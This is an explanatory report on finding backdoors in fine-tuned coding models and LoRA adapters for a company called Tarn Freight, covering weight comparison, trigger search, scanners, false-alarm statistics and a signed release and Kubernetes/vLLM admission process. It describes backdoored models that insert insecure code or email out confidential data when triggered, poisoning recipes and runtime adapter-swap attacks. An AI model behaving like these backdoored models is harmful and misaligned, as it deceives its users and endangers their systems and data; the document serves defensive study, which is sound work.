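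This comparison depends on having a genuine copy of the base model. If a supplier edits a base model, fine-tunes it and then offers the edited version as the "original", both files contain the edit, so subtracting one from the other won't reveal it. Tarn Freight therefore needs the base model's hashes from a source that the supplier doesn't control, ideally the base publisher's signed manifest. A lineage test can't replace the hashes because it can't show that a copy is unmodified. Even with a genuine base, the comparison can't find a backdoor that the base's publisher put there.

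### Reading what the change does

Subtracting the base model's weights shows where a fine-tuned model changed, but a team also needs to know what the change does. Bulut tries to determine this in the main experiment. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its internal state with a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Bulut's script compares parts of the weight change with the same lists and prints the most affected tokens on a single page. A large language model then reads the page, six example tasks and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flags the fine-tuned model if it finds a security-relevant change that the brief doesn't cover.

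In most of the tests, the backdoor made generated code send web requests to the wrong address by replacing the ending ".test" with ".invalid" when the trigger was present. A row on one page showed that the fine-tuning favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tuned models did this. The tests used Gemma 3 270M, a very small model.

| Fine-tuned models | Flagged |
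|---|---|
| Backdoored, all weights trained | 40 of 47 |
| Clean, all weights trained | 7 of 320 |
| Same backdoor, but the brief allows the new address | 1 of 47 |
| Backdoor uses a lookalike address | 11 of 16 |
| Backdoor adds an extra request | 6 of 15 |
| Backdoor changes one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 |

In all 40 correct detections, the reviewer also described the change correctly, which gives a team something specific to check. Its use of the brief also matters, because a company may have good reasons for moving its code to a new address. The language model may not be essential, because a simple script that applied fixed rules to the same page did nearly as well, and Bulut found no statistically significant difference between the two.

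The failure on adapters is the most important result for Tarn Freight, which trains an adapter. The same reviewer caught most of those 48 adapters when given evidence from running the model, so the backdoors were detectable, but not from this summary of the weights. The detectors that did work on adapters were trained on known poisoned adapters. Bulut's method needs only clean fine-tuned models for reference and no examples of backdoors, which would be an advantage if it worked on adapters.

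### Most alarms would be false

Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 contains a Lazarus edit and a company scans them all with the five-feature detector. The detector will probably catch the edited one. It will also flag 9.7% of the 999 clean ones, or about 97. Fewer than 1% of its alarms will therefore be real. The general formula is

P(tampered | alarm) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of checkpoints that someone has tampered with, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate.

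Suppose the company then requires two alarms, the second from a check that has the same error rates but makes its mistakes completely independently. Only about nine of the 97 clean checkpoints would fail both checks, and about 8% of the double alarms would be real. The price is that the pair would catch 84% of edited checkpoints instead of 91%. The same calculation for the other methods gives:

| Check | Tampered models caught | False alarms per 1,000 models | Share of alarms that are real |
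|---|---|---|---|
| Five-feature detector | 91% | 97 | 0.9% |
| Two independent checks with those rates | 84% | 9 | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra audit | 73% | 10 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 audit | 56% | 19 | 3% |
| Bulut's one-page summary | 85% | 22 | 4% |

The false-alarm figures for the two AI audits are very uncertain because they are based on only one and two wrongly flagged checkpoints, respectively. Bulut's figures apply only to small, fully fine-tuned models with one kind of backdoor.

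Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent. Two detectors that both look for unusually large neurons will tend to flag the same harmless models, and the second would add nothing if they always agreed. Comparing the model with its base model is a better second check because it uses different evidence.

Nobody knows how many models contain a backdoor, so one in 1,000 is an assumption. If the true figure is lower, an even smaller share of alarms will be real. An alarm means much more if a team already has reason to suspect the model. Suppose a model's signature fails to verify and the team puts the chance of tampering at one in ten. An alarm from the five-feature detector would raise that estimate to about one in two.

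If the chance of a Lazarus edit was one in 1,000 before the scan, a negative result lowers it to about one in 10,500. The result provides little information about other backdoors, including the one in "customs-payments" if it came from poisoned code.

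## Can a backdoor be found by testing the model's behaviour?

A scan of Tarn Freight's weights could easily miss the backdoor in "customs-payments", but the backdoor still has to change the code the model writes. The team can look for that change by giving the model coding tasks and checking its answers. This also works for hosted models, whose weights the customer never sees. It is hard to get the trigger into the tests because random prompts almost never contain a rare trigger. Tests aimed at likely triggers do much better, and search methods can recover some triggers that nobody thought of, mostly fixed phrases.

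### What 3,000 clean answers show

Suppose the team takes 3,000 prompts at random from its developers' real requests, and none of the answers contains a command that contacts an outside server. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in n prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 prompts. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of this kind.

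A backdoor can easily stay below that limit. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, the chance that the tests include it at all is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

The team would need about 300,000 prompts to raise the chance of hitting the trigger to 95%. Developers would hit it much sooner, about once every five working days if each of the 400 sends 50 requests a day.

The 0.1% limit also applies only to prompts like those in the sample. No task in a public programming benchmark includes the name "customs-payments", so the benchmark can't show how the model behaves when a prompt names that repository, however many tasks it has. The calculation works only for failures that a clean model never makes. Every coding model sometimes leaves out a permission check, so the team has to compare rates of insecure code instead.

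### Comparing the model with its base

In a comparison test, the fine-tuned model and its base model get the same coding tasks, with the same settings and compression. The team runs static analysis on both sets of answers and looks for weaknesses that have become more common. It also runs each task with and without a possible trigger, because fine-tuning on careless code can make a model less secure everywhere. The effect of one trigger is then

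Δ = (f₁ − f₀) − (b₁ − b₀)

where f is the share of insecure answers from the fine-tuned model, b is the share from the base model, and 1 and 0 mean with and without the trigger. Suppose the fine-tuned model leaves out the permission check in 90% of answers for "customs-payments" and 12% elsewhere, while the base model's rates are 31% and 30%. Then Δ is 77 percentage points, which is far too large to ignore.

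As with weights, the subtraction cancels any backdoor already in the base model, so the team should also look at f₁ − f₀ on its own. The base model can barely write Tarn Freight's routing language, so it is also a poor reference for that language. The last approved version of the company's own model is a better reference, unless it was trained on the same poisoned code.

Static analysis won't detect a missing permission check, but the team can run the generated function as a user without permission and see whether it refuses. A recent language model is better than static analysis at finding weaknesses that an attacker has disguised. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 vulnerable samples rewritten to get past static analysis and 150 rewritten to get past GPT-4. GPT-4 found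 36% of the first set and 12% of the second, while GPT-5 mini found 95% of both. All 300 samples were vulnerable, so the test didn't measure false alarms.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is a large-scale example of such testing, although it compared contexts within each model instead of comparing a model with its base. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of answers when the prompt contained no such description, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

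A team that tests this many contexts will find some differences by luck. If the 19% and 27% rates each came from 250 answers, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, or three or four times in 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike did find statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. A team that finds one suspicious context should repeat the test on new tasks. It would need about 410 answers with the trigger and 410 without to have an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 19% to 27%.

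### Choosing likely triggers

An attacker who wants to harm a particular company needs a trigger that occurs in that company's work, which gives its platform team a good place to start. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) adds some less obvious candidates. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents with backdoors that reacted to the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or its level of formality. Tarn Freight's list might look like this:

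| Kind of trigger | What to put in the prompt | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | A file path in "customs-payments" | The same file in an invented repository |
| Internal package | An import of the company's login library | A public library that does the same job |
| Date | Today's date, next January, a date in 2028 | Dates before the model's release |
| Customer | A large customer's name in a comment | An invented company name |
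| Place or network | An office city, an internal network address | Another city or address |
| Language or style | A request in Polish, the company's code format | The same request in English, another format |
| Routine comment | A standard security review note | A comment of the same length on another subject |

The names should appear where the assistant would normally see them. An agent usually sees them in places such as file paths and imports, so a prompt that only mentions "customs-payments" in a sentence may not trigger the backdoor.

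Targeted tests make much better use of 3,000 prompts. The team could write ten tasks for each of its 300 repositories and flag any repository where the model leaves out the permission check at least eight times. At the rates in the earlier example, this would flag "customs-payments" 93% of the time, and the chance of wrongly flagging any other repository would be below one in 2,000. Real repositories differ more than this calculation assumes, so a flagged one still needs the comparison with the base model.

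Combinations are much harder to cover. If a backdoor activates only for a certain repository, customer and month together, a team with 300 repositories and 50 customers would have to test 180,000 combinations to cover all 12 months. The team can test each item separately and then try combinations only for the repositories that matter most, such as those that handle payments or logins.

### A model that misbehaved only on Linux code

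The closest published case to "customs-payments" comes from the security company AISLE. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada trained adapters that made five open-weight coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM add a harmless marker line whenever they fixed a bug in the Linux kernel. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one GPU, and cost about $30.

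| Test prompts | Number | Answers with the marker, all five models |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel files whose paths appeared in training | 150 | 100% |
| Four Linux kernel files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C projects and other operating-system kernels | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real production fixes | 166 | 0% |

The models also fixed the original bug every time, so a reviewer who checked only the fix would have approved the code. The marker usually appeared a few lines into the function, where it looked like a forgotten debugging message. Mada attributes the reaction to file paths and coding style together, though these tests don't separate the two.

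The trigger was so precise because the training data included near misses. Most runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 were Linux fixes with the marker and 787 were similar fixes in other C code without it. The publisher of an adapter could easily include that many examples, but a developer who could only commit files to Tarn Freight's repositories would struggle to plant them.

A tester who tried a single Linux file and compared the answer with the base model's would have found this backdoor at once. Hundreds of tests on other code found nothing. Mada therefore advises companies to test in the contexts an attacker would most want to target. Even in the right context, a subtle vulnerability would be harder to recognise than a marker line.

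### How close does a guess have to be?

Most backdoors are less precise than AISLE's, so a tester may not need the exact trigger to set one off. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues removed parts of a five-token trigger and found that many models still reacted. In a very small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words also set off backdoors in two models with 7 billion weights.

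A guess has to be close in the right way, however. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested this on the Qwen adapters from the May 2026 weight-detection experiments, which label prompts as malicious or harmless. The poisoned examples taught them to call a malicious prompt harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the trigger worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%. Lelle then tried other openings on an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples:

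| Opening of the malicious prompt | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|
| The phrase used in training | 100% |
| Other RFC references with a section number | 96% |
| RFC references without a section number | 90% |
| ISO, OWASP, CWE or NIST references with a section number | 17% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The adapter had learned to react to "RFC", so a tester who tried only ISO, OWASP, CWE or NIST references would have seen a much weaker effect, even though these also point to numbered technical documents and look much the same to a person.

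Lelle turned this into a detector that tries 21 openings and flags an adapter if one opening works unusually well or if many work a little. It caught all 30 poisoned adapters as long as the list included some RFC reference, even without the exact phrase. With no RFC references on the list, it caught 25 or 26, depending on the statistic used. The adapters it missed were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for the trigger to work reliably. The detector raised no false alarms, but the test included only four clean adapters, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 50%.

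Other models learned different cues from similar data. A small Llama model reacted to almost any prompt that began with "per". When Lelle replaced the RFC phrase with one about an administrator's permission, the backdoor still worked after small changes of wording but reacted to none of the other kinds of opening. A test list therefore needs to vary individual words as well as subjects. These adapters also had only two possible answers, which makes a backdoor far easier to spot than in generated code.

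### Searching for the insecure code

A team can also search for what a backdoor produces, without knowing its trigger. Yan and colleagues built a scanner called CodeScan for this purpose. It relies on the fact that once a poisoned model has written the first token of the attacker's code, it tends to write the rest even if the trigger is absent. The scanner works as follows:

1. Choose a type of vulnerability and about 20 ordinary prompts where it could occur.
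2. Add one token to the end of every prompt, and let the model continue.
3. Check whether many of the continuations have the same structure, ignoring names and values.
4. If they do, ask a language model whether that structure contains the vulnerability.
5. Repeat with the next token in the vocabulary.

Yan and colleagues tested three vulnerabilities, including switched-off certificate checks, which let an attacker impersonate a server. The CodeScan scanner flagged all 84 poisoned models with 7 billion weights and recovered the attacker's code correctly from 81 of them. It wrongly flagged two of 27 clean models. A scan took just under an hour on average. BAIT, an older scanner that looks for identical wording, wrongly flagged 19 of the 27 clean models because ordinary code is also repetitive.

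CodeScan needs no access to the weights, so a customer could use it on a hosted model that can continue a given text. It finds only the vulnerabilities that someone thought to look for, and only if the attacker's code has a recognisable beginning. A missing permission check has no such beginning, so CodeScan would probably miss the backdoor in "customs-payments".

### Microsoft's search for unknown triggers

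In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger. It needs access to the model's files, but it requires no model training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal.

The scanner starts by making the model reproduce its training data. It sends only the marker that opens the user's turn in the chat template, and collects the model's output under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with whole poisoned examples, trigger included, and reproduce these more accurately than clean ones. The scanner picks out strings that recur in the output, places each in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three signals:

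- Attention: the model processes a trigger almost separately, so the rest of the prompt draws little on it.
- Entropy: the output becomes more predictable.
- Divergence: the output moves away from what the model would otherwise have written.

It combines them into one score for each candidate string x:

L(x) = average over prompts of (γL_attention + δL_entropy + ζL_divergence)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. The scanner then tries the ten lowest-scoring strings. It flags the model if one of them makes the answers to unrelated prompts nearly identical, or more than doubles the share of code in which CodeQL finds a vulnerability.

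The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and five of six whose backdoor produced insecure code. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still doubled the rate of vulnerable code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 21%.

Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and less well when it produces open-ended insecure code. Six models are too few to measure the difference. An attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger, as AISLE did, so that a partly recovered trigger would not activate the backdoor.

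The search also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. If the trigger is a condition, such as the code being for Linux, it may never appear as a string that the scanner could extract.

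### Triggers that are ideas

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method better suited to such triggers. They train a clean reference model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect model's. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns everything except the backdoor. They then give both models a varied set of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models' internal activity differs.

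Prompts on subjects close to the trigger tend to rank near the top. Gushing praise of Harry Potter triggered the backdoor in one test model, and prompts about the books ranked high even when they didn't trigger it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the top ten groups of prompts scored 0.30 to 0.74 across eight backdoored models, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

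The result is a ranked list of prompts for an investigator to read, and it doesn't establish whether the model has a backdoor. Tarn Freight could match the two models on prompts from half of its repositories and rank prompts from the other half, then swap the halves. If "customs-payments" ranked highest, the team would know to run comparison tests there. None of the eight backdoors affected code, so this use is untested.

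Two other approaches use the model's internals to find clues about the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovers words of the trigger from the weights, and these words could then be tried in behavioural tests. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reconstructs the meaning of a trigger from the model's internal activity. This method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

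### Watching the adapter while it runs

A trigger that no test included can still be caught when a developer's prompt contains it. Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, describe a monitor that checks each prompt before the model answers. It watches how strongly the adapter's A matrices respond to each token. A trigger tends to cause a sharp spike at a few tokens, which the monitor measures in each matrix as

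s = M log(1 + M/m)

where M is the strongest response to any token in the prompt and m is the average response. The monitor watches only the 5% of matrices that vary least on 40 ordinary prompts, and rejects a prompt whose combined score is far above normal.

In tests on 75 backdoored adapters, LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of prompts containing a trigger and 3.4% of clean ones. Watching every matrix caught only 81% of the triggers, because normal variation hid some of the spikes. The check added about 30 milliseconds per prompt.

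The backdoors in these tests made models answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or insert negative remarks, so the results may not apply to code. At 20,000 requests a day, the monitor would wrongly reject nearly 700 clean ones, and perhaps more if internal code looks unusual compared with the general prompts used to set the threshold. The attacker could also add a training penalty that smooths out the spikes, as Obidov and Guo acknowledge.

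Tarn Freight merges its adapter into the base model before serving it, which removes the separate A matrices that LoRAScan monitors. The team could still run LoRAScan offline, using the unmerged adapter and a sample of real prompts. False alarms would not interrupt anyone's work, and the highest-scoring prompts would be good candidates for comparison tests.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Any of these methods may correctly flag a model's behaviour even though nobody attacked the model. Chen and colleagues found natural backdoors in normally trained code models, and these could set off an alarm. The backdoors' success rates ranged from 3% to 74% when the models judged whether code was defective, and from 1% to 22% when they described or repaired code. In one case, changing the name "id" to "jupyter_eid" made the coding model StarCoder describe a function that closes something as one that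 opens it. Planted triggers in comparable models worked nearly every time.

DeepSeek-R1's response to mentions of Tibet is probably another example. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training gave certain names negative associations, which then affected the code.

A high success rate therefore suggests an attack, but a low one doesn't rule it out, since clean training can weaken a planted backdoor to a similar level. Internal activity may not show whether a backdoor was planted either. In the models that Chen and colleagues examined, inputs with planted triggers formed a separate cluster in the deeper layers, while those with natural triggers were mixed with ordinary code.

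Tarn Freight has better evidence in its own records. If the base model reacts to the same trigger, the cause predates the company's training. If it doesn't, the team can search the training snapshot for the trigger, remove the examples that contain it and train again. If the effect disappears, the team can check the version history to see whether one person added those examples recently or many people wrote them over the years. The model is unsafe to use in "customs-payments" in either case, so the team can withdraw it before it knows which case applies.

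## Which checks should a model pass before developers can use it?

No single test is enough to approve Tarn Freight's model, so the company needs a release process that combines several checks and enforces their results. The process below has five steps. Outside files are quarantined first, servers load models only from the internal registry, two people approve each version, the serving cluster rejects any model that lacks the required evidence, and developers get the new version in stages.

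| Step | Evidence required | Who approves | If it fails | Urgent exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Publisher's hash or signature, safe file format, reviewed template and code | A platform engineer | The file stays isolated | A security engineer can shorten the waiting period for a security fix |
| Registry | Signed training and compression records | Nobody, because only automated jobs can add files | The registry rejects the file | None |
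| Promotion | Test report for this exact file | One platform engineer and one security engineer | The model remains a candidate | Go back to the last approved version |
| Admission | All signed records, including the approval | Software applies the rule | The server doesn't start | Both approvers sign a temporary exception |
| Rollout | Problem reports and code scans from each group of users | Head of the platform team | Everyone returns to the previous version | Skip a stage if the previous version is unsafe |

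### Quarantine and the internal registry

A company should quarantine, scan and check a model before developers can use it, because loading a model can run code. The quarantine machine should have no access to the company's source code or passwords. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that cyber agencies from eight countries issued jointly, recommends the same treatment for data from outside, which organisations should keep on isolated systems, scan automatically, and move only after it passes a basic security check.

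Tarn Freight's download job should request an exact version, record the hashes and reject pickle files. An engineer should then read any custom code and compare the chat template with the last approved one. Software packages should go through quarantine too, and new versions should wait there for about a week. That wait would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM packages, which were removed within hours.

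Files that pass go into the internal registry, and firewall rules stop training and serving machines from contacting public hubs. The software company Red Hat warned in September 2026 that a server that downloads an adapter from a hub at startup can load a changed file that nobody chose to deploy. The label "tarn-coder, latest" creates a similar problem inside the company, because the file it refers to can change. Servers should request a model by its hash instead.

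Few people need access to the stored weights. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends keeping access rights to model registries to a minimum and monitoring changes to the models in them. It also suggests considering a ban on all human access to weights. Tarn Freight can come close to this by letting only its training, compression and testing jobs write to the registry.

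### From candidate to approved

A new model enters the registry as a candidate. Promoting it should add a signed approval for its hash and leave the tested files unchanged.

The testing job should sign a report that gives the model's hash, the server settings, the version of the test set and the results. Coding benchmarks are not enough. Red Hat recommends a separate set of security prompts, including some that should never make the model use a tool and some that contain confidential-looking text. Tarn Freight would add its tests for individual repositories.

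A wrong hash or a missing signature should block the model automatically, since neither is likely to happen by chance in a working process. A statistical alarm should start an investigation instead, because clean models can trigger one too. At the five-feature weight detector's false-positive rate, a company that released a clean model every month could expect about one false alarm a year. The team should set its thresholds before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to excuse a model it has spent weeks on.

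Two people who didn't run the training should approve each model. They can check that the evidence is complete and that somebody has explained every alarm, but they can't see hidden behaviour in the weights any better than anyone else. Requiring two approvers also prevents someone who steals a single account from approving a model.

### An admission rule in plain words

Tarn Freight's rule could read as follows. The cluster may start a model server only if all of these statements are true:

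1. The company's compression job signed the model, and two authorised people signed its approval.
2. The model's records lead back to a base model whose hash is on the approved list.
3. A signed training record identifies the exact data, code, software environment and settings.
4. The weights are in safetensors files, and the model needs no custom code from its publisher.
5. A signed report shows that the model with this exact hash passed the current tests.

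The second and third conditions require a chain of records. The compressed model's record identifies the merged model, whose record identifies the adapter and the base model. The adapter's record identifies the training data. A rule that checked only the compression record would accept a correctly compressed copy of a model built on an unapproved base.

The rule also needs a list of withdrawn hashes, since old signatures stay valid. The team must decide whether Kubernetes, the system that runs Tarn Freight's servers, should admit or refuse new workloads when the checking software is down. Refusing is safer, but a crashed model server then can't restart until the checker works again.

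### How Kubernetes tools enforce the rule

Kubernetes starts software in units called pods. Before it creates a pod, a program called an admission controller can inspect the request and refuse it. Block, a payments company, points out that Kubernetes doesn't check by itself who built or signed the software in a pod, so companies have to add this check.

The open-source tool Kyverno can do this. Its rule type for verifying signatures and attestations became stable in version 1.17, released in February 2026, according to Attested Delivery's *Enforce at Admission, Not by Convention*. The same guide recommends checking signatures at admission because an engineer who deploys by hand during an outage will bypass a check that is only a step in the normal release script, whereas the admission controller inspects that request too.

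Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, published a working Kyverno rule that reads a model's bill of materials. It admits a model only under these conditions:

- The model comes from the internal registry, and the request identifies it by hash.
- The operator's key signed the model.
- The same key signed a CycloneDX bill of materials for it.
- The bill lists an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence.

The cluster refused one model with a valid signature from the trusted key because its bill listed the GPL version 3 licence. Checking a licence doesn't detect backdoors, but the same method could check the base model's hash or a test result. Mikhalev also tests the rule every day and after every change by trying to start seven pods. The cluster must admit one and refuse six, each for the right reason. Tarn Freight should do the same, because a rule that has stopped working looks the same as one that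 never finds a problem.

Tarn Freight would need to change the published licence condition, which is met if at least one model in the bill has an allowed licence. A bill that listed both a base model and an adapter could therefore pass because of the adapter's licence alone. Tarn Freight's rule should check every component or specify which component to check.

This kind of rule also works only for models that the team packages as container images. If a pod reads its weights from a shared disk, the admission controller can read the name of the disk but not the files on it. For this case, Sigstore's Kubernetes add-on puts a small program into the pod that verifies the model's signature before the server starts and stops the pod if verification fails. The program doesn't check again later, so the disk should be read-only.

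Tarn Freight also has to protect the signature rule from changes. Users of the University of Münster's cluster can set signature rules for their own section, but anyone with write access to that section can change or delete them (*Image Validation*). Tarn Freight should use a rule that covers the whole cluster and let only its security administrators edit it.

### Adapters can arrive after the check

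Some serving software can load an adapter into a server that is already running. The pod doesn't change, so the admission controller has nothing to inspect.

Red Hat demonstrated the problem on vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, by reproducing an attack from the security company Origin. The attack used a 35 MB adapter trained on 270 examples, 130 of them poisoned. The adapter made a small Qwen model email confidential drug research to an outside address while answering the user normally. Harmless requests, including one to email a colleague, worked as expected. An attacker could load, use and unload the adapter with three requests. Afterwards, the server was back in its original state and its log showed little more than a few successful requests.

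In the demonstration, the new adapter handled only requests that named it. An attacker could presumably reach other developers by unloading an approved adapter and loading a malicious one under the same name.

Loading adapters this way is off by default and works only if an administrator turns on LoRA support and sets the variable VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING. vLLM's *Security* warns that this "is not a secure operation" and should be open only to trusted administrators. But Unsloth's *LoRA Hot Swapping Guide* tells readers to set the variable, and *Lora Dynamic Loading*, from the vLLM management platform AIBrix, lists it as a requirement. Red Hat adds that the setting sometimes reaches production when a team copies a development configuration.

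An API key gives little protection here. The key that a developer's editor uses to request code also works for vLLM's adapter-loading function, so anyone with the key could load an adapter if that function were enabled. Another vLLM function, which updates the model's weights, doesn't require the key.

Adapters can also reach a server less obviously, through add-ons that fetch an adapter when a request names one the server hasn't loaded. vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* describes one add-on that looks in a local folder and another that downloads from Hugging Face. The folder add-on checks that the adapter's configuration is valid and names the right base model, but the documentation mentions no check of signatures or hashes. The documentation's example also stores the weights in a ".bin" file, which usually indicates the pickle format.

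Tarn Freight merges its adapter into the base model, so it doesn't need any of these functions and can take the following steps:

- Leave LoRA support off and the loading variable unset.
- Set vLLM's list of plug-ins to empty, because an unset list loads every available plug-in of most types.
- Put a proxy in front of the server that passes on only chat and completion requests.
- Keep developer mode off, since it lets callers run internal commands.
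- Give only the server's own account write access to its cache folders, because vLLM loads cached files without verifying them and some can run code.

Red Hat recommends three rules to prevent the variable from being set. One rejects container images that set it, another stops pods that set it, and the third searches all of a company's clusters and either reports the setting or removes it. These rules check configuration files for the variable's name, so they could miss a startup script that sets it inside the container. A more direct test is to send a loading request to the running server and confirm that the request fails.

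A company that serves a few separate adapters can have vLLM load them at startup, as Red Hat advises. The startup option takes a folder path, so another program has to check the files' hashes first.

Companies with hundreds of adapters may need to load them on demand, as Anyscale describes for Ray Serve, a serving system that loads adapters directly from cloud storage. Such a company could write its own vLLM add-on to copy each adapter to a private folder, apply the admission rule to the copy and then load it. The company would have to turn off the standard add-ons, because vLLM tries each add-on in turn until one succeeds, so a standard one might load an adapter that the company's own had just rejected.

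### Gradual rollout and urgent exceptions

Tarn Freight could give a new version to 20 developers for a week, then to 100 for another week, and then to all 400. This works well for finding ordinary faults, such as bad suggestions in one programming language, but much less well for finding a rare backdoor. The first 20 developers would send about 5,000 requests in their week, which gives only a 5% chance of hitting a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 requests, and the developer would still have to notice something wrong with the answer.

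Developers who work on the "customs-payments" repository should get the model last, because a backdoor could do the most damage there. The pilot then won't show how the model behaves on that repository, so the team has to test it there thoroughly before the rollout starts.

Urgent exceptions should be rare, because a coding assistant is seldom critical. If the current version turns out to be unsafe, the team can return to the previous version or the unmodified base model. The team should always keep at least one of these approved and ready. If neither is safe, developers can work without the assistant for a day.

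The team may still need an exception, for instance when a security fix to the server software works only with a newly compressed model. Both approvers should sign the exception, and it should cover one model hash, apply to a named group of developers and expire after a few days. It can postpone slow tests but should not waive the conditions on the signer, the base model or the file format, since software checks these in minutes.

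### What official guidance asks for

The guidance from the eight countries is the closest match to this process. It recommends that organisations keep a registry of the specific model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and test every new version before use. The advice is general, and each organisation sets its own priorities. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) first published the guidance on October 16, 2025. In March 2026, the agencies added the advice on quarantine and a section on testing models' performance (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

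The agencies list pruning (removing some of a model's weights), compression and fine-tuning as ways to reduce some kinds of tampering. These methods may disrupt malware hidden in the weights, but the experiments on clean training and compression show that neither reliably removes a backdoor.

NIST's document, final since July 26, 2024, tells organisations to verify the integrity, origin and security of any model they acquire, and it explicitly includes "adaptation layers", which would cover adapters. It also tells them to scan all models for backdoors and to retest a model whenever they retrain it or add a data source. NIST doesn't specify how well a scan has to work, and it describes the document as a starting point rather than a checklist. The document leaves out deployment, so it doesn't cover admission rules or loading adapters at run time.

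The general framework that NIST's document builds on may soon cover part of this gap. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) published *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* as a draft on December 17, 2025, and took comments until January 30, 2026. It still appears to be a draft. According to the security company Cycode, it covers gradual rollout and preventing a return to versions with known weaknesses.

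OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is more specific. Its current stable version, 1.0, has 191 testable requirements at three levels. Level 1 applies to every AI system, including internal tools, and OWASP advises at least level 2 for most production systems. A draft of the chapter on *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* included a level 1 requirement that all model artefacts, including adapters, have authorised signatures, verified both at admission and when the server loads them. If the final wording is similar, a server that loads unsigned adapters on demand does not meet level 1.

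### Adjusting the checks to the change

| | Adapter from a public hub | New in-house adapter | Minor retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Publisher's signature, if there is one | Complete training record | New training record |
| Data | Usually not available to inspect | Filter the whole snapshot | Filter the snapshot and review what has changed |
| Weights | Scan, and confirm the matching base model | Compare the merged model with its base | Compare the merged model with its base |
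| Behaviour | All tests, plus a search for unknown triggers | All tests | All automated tests |
| Rollout | Longest pilot, with no sensitive repositories | Two weeks in stages | One week with 20 developers |

Tarn Freight should normally refuse adapters from public hubs. It can't inspect their training data, and Red Hat's example of a malicious adapter took about six minutes to train on a consumer graphics card. If a public adapter does something useful, the company may be able to train its own version over a weekend. An exception makes more sense for a publisher that signs its work and provides its training data.

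A minor retraining needs almost the same tests as a new adapter, because a few dozen new examples may be enough to plant a simple backdoor. But the team doesn't need to review the base model, tokenizer and chat template again if their hashes haven't changed. It can also compare the new data snapshot with the last one and read only the additions, which might be a few hundred files instead of 300 repositories.

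### What the process costs, and who uses one

No one seems to have published measurements of how much work such a process creates. For their proposed gate, Tan and colleagues plan to record how often users have to ask for exceptions and how often quarantine notices list what to fix.

By a rough estimate, running the tests at Tarn Freight would probably take less time than reviewing the results. Suppose the team runs 3,000 test tasks on both the new model and the previous one. If each answer takes 30 seconds and the servers handle 20 at a time, the tests finish in two and a half hours. If the tests flag 2% of the new model's answers and an engineer spends ten minutes on each, the review takes ten hours. The staged rollout then adds two weeks. Developers keep the previous version during that time, so they miss only whatever the new version would have improved.

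Setting everything up is probably a bigger obstacle. Some of the tools are still immature, and Red Hat's model registry was only a preview feature in September 2026.

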